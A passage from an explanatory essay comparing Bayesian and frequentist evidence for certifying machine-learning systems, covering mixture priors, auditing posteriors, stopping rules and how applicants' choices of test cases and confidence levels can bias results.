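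The prior may also conflict with the results, as it did in the worked example after a test result of 10. The FDA describes using mixture priors to reduce the prior's influence in such cases. Suppose the engineers give 80% weight to the original prior and 20% to a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 5, in case the new type is unlike the old ones. After a result of 10, almost all the weight moves to the wide prior, and the interval becomes about 7.7 to 11.5 instead of 3.61 to 6.39. After a result of 3, the original prior keeps 64% of the weight.

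The assessors may still disagree about the 20%, but an applicant who includes it has stated the chance that the earlier panels are irrelevant, and the data can then reveal that irrelevance.

### Checking the computation and the coverage

An approximate posterior over a network's weights is much harder to audit than a confidence interval for an average, which an auditor can check with a calculator. The FDA acknowledges that the usual sampling algorithms may miss part of a posterior. For complex models, it recommends testing the computation on simulated data. It also says sponsors should report convergence diagnostics, software versions, code, and random seeds.

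These measures make a calculation reproducible, but for a large network they can't show that the approximation is close to the true posterior. An applicant can avoid this problem by training the network conventionally, treating it as fixed, and calculating a posterior for its average overstatement or its failure rate. These analyses have only one or two unknown quantities, so an auditor can check them with ordinary numerical methods. This solution is weaker for an applicant who wants credit for the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network. The authority should then treat those estimates like any other model output and test them on new data.

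Another objection is that a 95% credible interval need not contain the true value 95% of the time. Engineers can correct prediction intervals with conformal calibration, but for an average or a failure rate they have to calculate how the method would perform across a range of plausible values, as in the panel table. This calculation shows where the method does badly but doesn't guarantee coverage at the true value. An authority that requires coverage whatever the true value is has to accept the longer tests or wider intervals of the frequentist approach.

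### Judgment in frequentist evidence

Frequentist evidence has no prior, but applicants make other choices that affect the result just as much, such as the stopping rule. Suppose two teams each want to show that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Each tests it on 4,000 demands and sees one failure, on the last demand. The first team had planned to run exactly 4,000 demands. A system at the limit would have at most one failure in that many demands 9% of the time, so the team can't claim at 95% confidence that its system meets the limit. The second team had planned to continue until the first failure. A system at the limit would last that long only 1.8% of the time, so this team can make the claim.

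The two records are identical, and only the teams' intentions differ. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give both systems a 91% probability of meeting the limit. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that a frequentist has to adjust for repeated looks at the data, while Bayesian conclusions remain coherent without one. Repeated looks can still raise the rate of wrong approvals under a Bayesian rule, and the FDA asks sponsors to specify a criterion for each look.

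Applicants can also make a minor change after each failed attempt at the 2,995-demand test and start a new one. A system exactly at the limit then has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Each test is valid by itself, but the authority may see only the one that passed.

The choice of test cases can have the same effect as a favorable prior. The intervals in the earlier example cover common cases better than rare ones, so their overall coverage is 96% on a test set with 5% rare cases and 87% on one with 50%. Engineers also decide how to group the cases, and grouping by maneuver can hide a weakness that grouping by stringer would reveal. The confidence level is also a choice. Raising it from 95% to 99% increases the number of failure-free tests needed from 2,995 to 4,603, and no theorem determines which level is right.

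The remedies are much the same as for priors. The applicant can submit the test plan, the groups and the stopping rule in advance, disclose every attempt, and show how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. An authority can standardize many of these choices, for example by prescribing the confidence level and having a separate team collect the test data. Priors are harder to standardize because they depend on each product's history. But once the applicant has written the prior down, an assessor can dispute a specific number, whereas an assessor may need to know how the aircraft will be flown to notice that the mix of test cases is favorable.
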